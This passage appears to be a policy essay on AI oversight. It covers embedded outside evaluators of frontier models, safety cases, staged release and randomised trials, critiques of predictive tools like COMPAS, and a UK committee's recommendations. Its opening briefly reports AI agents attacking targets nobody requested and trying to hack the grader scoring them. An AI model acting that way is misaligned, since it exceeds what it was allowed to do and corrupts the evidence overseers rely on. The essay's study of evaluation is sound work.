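Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants outsiders to see still more of the most capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was partly a reaction to an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the grader that was evaluating them, and a good score is weak evidence if an agent can tamper with it.

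Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like that of employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. He would also slow the growth of the models' abilities so that safety work can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and proposed making them part of future legislation. He also argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it.

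His main concern is catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. A hospital that buys a product built on one of them would benefit from what the evaluators find, but it would still have to test the product on its own patients.

The best objection is that inspection does not yet work well enough to decide who may deploy what. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems on which it could measure progress. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a clinical experiment in which researchers' ability to detect hazards from a model's internals exceeded the model's ability to reflect them in its answers by 53 percentage points. Finding the information inside the model did not mean that anyone could use it to correct the answers.

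That experiment is also somewhat encouraging for inspectors. The model's internals contained signs of danger that its answers did not reflect, so a monitor reading them might have raised an alarm even if nobody could repair the model. Casper and colleagues' argument also does not require a complete explanation of a model, since better attacks and better documents are useful without one.

### How a safety case combines evidence

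A safety case lets an organisation use inspection where it helps without depending on it entirely. Its writer states a claim about a particular use, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Suppose the benefits agency claims that wrong flags will leave fewer than 100 households a year without any money for more than three days:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Result |
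|---|---|---|
| The model rarely flags such households wrongly | No severe errors in 1,000 test claims | At most 1,500 wrong flags a year |
| An emergency payment nearly always arrives within three days | 100 trial payments, all on time | At most 3% arrive late |
| Few households therefore go without money | 3% of 1,500 | At most 45 households a year |

Each limit has 95% confidence, so the agency can be at least 90% confident that both hold. If emergency payments are no more likely to fail for wrongly flagged households than for those in the trial, multiplying the limits supports the claim, even though neither test was large. But a mismatch in a household's bank details could both raise its fraud score and block the emergency payment. A reviewer who knows which inputs the model uses could spot this connection, and the agency could then run trial payments to households with mismatched details.

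A safety case can also end up justifying a decision already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although a safety case for that aircraft type had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives a reviewer something specific to challenge, but this depends on the reviewer having enough access, time and independence.

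Independence is also a problem for Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei gives this as a reason to bring in outside evaluators. However, a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also send them away, which is a good reason to require them by law.

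### Evaluation has to continue after release

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) begin *The Law of Evaluation* with a law school that nearly bought an AI platform under a contract forbidding any "test or review" of it. Last-minute negotiations removed the clause. They argue that even without such obstacles, the usual methods (benchmarks, red teams, impact assessments and audits) cannot establish whether an organisation does better with a system than without it, because they all lack a control group.

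A randomised trial with Colorado's labour department shows why a control group is useful. The department tried a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefits cases. Reviewers liked it, and the results were better than historical ones, but it saved no time compared with the control group. A department that relied on user feedback would have bought the tool expecting to save time. The tool may have made decisions more consistent across reviewers, which could be worth paying for.

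Ho and colleagues recommend pilots before full deployment, randomised trials early in use, and quality checks for as long as the system runs. A staged release fits this sequence, because the organisation starts with a small share of cases and expands only if the results are good enough. Suppose the agency's model makes a severe error in one claim in 1,000, and the agency chooses claims at random for the first month:

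| Share of claims in the first month | Claims | Payments held | Expected severe errors | Chance of no severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 833 | 42 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 10% | 4,167 | 208 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 41,667 | 2,083 | 42 | practically zero |

Starting with 2% would harm about one household but could easily miss the problem. Starting with 10% would almost certainly produce at least one severe error, but it would harm about four households. If severe errors occurred in only one claim in 10,000, even the 10% stage would have a 66% chance of producing none in a month. The agency should therefore decide when to expand based on how many cases it has checked, not how much time has passed.

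A staged release experiments on the claimants who go first, and some people object to it for that reason. A full launch is also an experiment, on far more people and usually without a control group. The objection has more force where one mistake could kill someone, or where nobody would notice a mistake. In those cases the agency would need strong evidence before even the smallest stage.

Ho and colleagues themselves raise the best practical objection, that duties to evaluate often turn into paperwork. US law has required federal agencies to set goals and measure their results since 1993, and critics found that agencies learned to choose goals they could easily meet. In 2023 the Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days on average and took 218. It then set its target for 2025 at 215 days. Its plan relies on automation to reduce the backlog but includes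 very little about measuring the accuracy of the automated steps.

Evaluation also tends to lack staff. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five who work full-time on evaluation. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses that affected people's rights in 2024, and its evaluation plan for 2025 mentioned none of them.

Ho and colleagues respond that evaluation needs independence and its own resources, and that agencies could link suppliers' payments to measured performance. Federal purchasing rules already let agencies demand a trial version before committing to a full purchase, and require contractors to keep evidence that a product meets its quality standards. These rules help an agency that has no money for evaluation, but because the supplier produces the evidence, it would not be independent unless the agency checked a sample.

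### Some decisions should not go to a predictive model

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) criticises the whole practice of organisations using machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and deciding how to treat them on that basis. It examines eight consequential uses, including some in criminal justice and hiring, and identifies seven recurring flaws. For example, the predicted outcome may not match what the organisation cares about, later cases may differ from those the model learned from, accuracy may vary between groups, and people may learn to game the system. Social outcomes may also be impossible to predict well, and the people affected often cannot challenge the result.

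The remaining flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, but that does not show that jail is a better response than a text message reminder. More accurate predictions would not fix this. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues therefore want those who build and use such systems to justify them, instead of leaving critics to prove harm.

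*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds that debates about AI ethics often assume that the products work. Some products attempt tasks that no system can do, and a test can hide this. Software that infers emotions from faces might match every label that onlookers gave to photographs without detecting what the people in them felt. A committee of British MPs and peers wants the practice banned, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026).

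Criminal sentencing is a less extreme example. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, subject to cautions. *The Open-Box Fallacy* describes a later study, which found that COMPAS did no better than either a model with two inputs or the pooled guesses of ordinary people. A court that uses a secret formula makes it harder for defendants to contest their scores, and it gains no accuracy if a simple formula does equally well.

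The strongest reply to these critics is that judges also make predictions, often badly. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City and estimated that an algorithm could have reduced the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. If they are right, refusing to use such a tool keeps many people in jail unnecessarily.

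The critics can answer that this was a simulation and did not test what judges would do with the scores. They can also object to comparing the model only with the existing process, because a court could instead send reminders or give judges more time. But a court that does neither cannot use those options as a reason to reject a better tool.

### What the Commons committee recommends

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) looks at the most advanced AI models. The committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules and urges the Government to close them. They include the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The committee also lists the lack of statutory powers of access, because the AI Security Institute tests models but relies on companies' cooperation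 and has no legal right to see a model before release.

These recommendations mainly reflect the view that high-stakes decisions need more than a provider's own test results. They also include some continued evaluation, since the committee wants compulsory incident reporting and powers to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee argues that the Government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. It does not present testing as sufficient, and calls for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm alongside rules for particular risks.

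Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, says in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the Prime Minister adopted many of the report's principles on 30 November. Even if those principles become law, they would not directly cover a fraud classifier that a benefits agency built for itself.

### Evidence that would change minds

People who hold the four positions disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Much of their disagreement is about four questions, and evidence could settle a good deal of it.

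**Do past cases represent future ones?** Anyone who relies on testing before release has to assume that they do. Srivastava's theorems show how badly this assumption can fail when a dangerous condition is rare in tests and common in use. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would help to check it. If the agency replayed past claims before each update and correctly predicted the number of flags ten times in a row, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give an 11 in 12 chance of predicting correctly for the next update. That record should persuade advocates of continued evaluation to accept lighter checks on routine updates. An error as large as the 21-fold one in OpenAI's deployment simulation should persuade advocates of testing before release to expand use more slowly.

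**Does anyone gain by manipulating the system?** A fraudster profits from manipulating a benefits model, whereas few patients would gain from doing the same to a sepsis model. If outside experts can break a system that passed its own red team's tests, advocates of testing should stop treating those tests as enough. Advocates of inspection could accept an uninspected system if attackers can achieve little by manipulating it, such as an agent that can only draft changes to bank details.

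**Can someone find and reverse a wrong decision?** Continued evaluation protects people only if errors come to light in time. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps in the law will leave some without redress. The agency could investigate a random sample of 500 payments it held a year ago. About 350 should belong to honest people. If 340 of those people got their money within a week, correction works well, and critics of prediction would have less reason to oppose this use. If most waited for months and never appealed, advocates of staged release should agree that the agency must stop holding payments automatically.

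**Is the alternative a worse human process?** A fair test would randomly assign cases to staff with and without the system and compare the same outcomes for both groups. It should also include a simple rule, since a complex model that does no better than a simple rule is hard to justify. In Amsterdam, the model did no better than caseworkers, which supports the critics. If a system clearly did better than both caseworkers and the simple rule, and people could appeal, many of the objections from Wang, Kapoor and colleagues would be weaker for that use. Someone who thinks it wrong to jail a person because of what similar people did would still object, however accurate the system was. But if caseworkers wrongly stopped twice as many payments as the model, those who want to wait for a full explanation of its internals would have to justify the harm done in the meantime.
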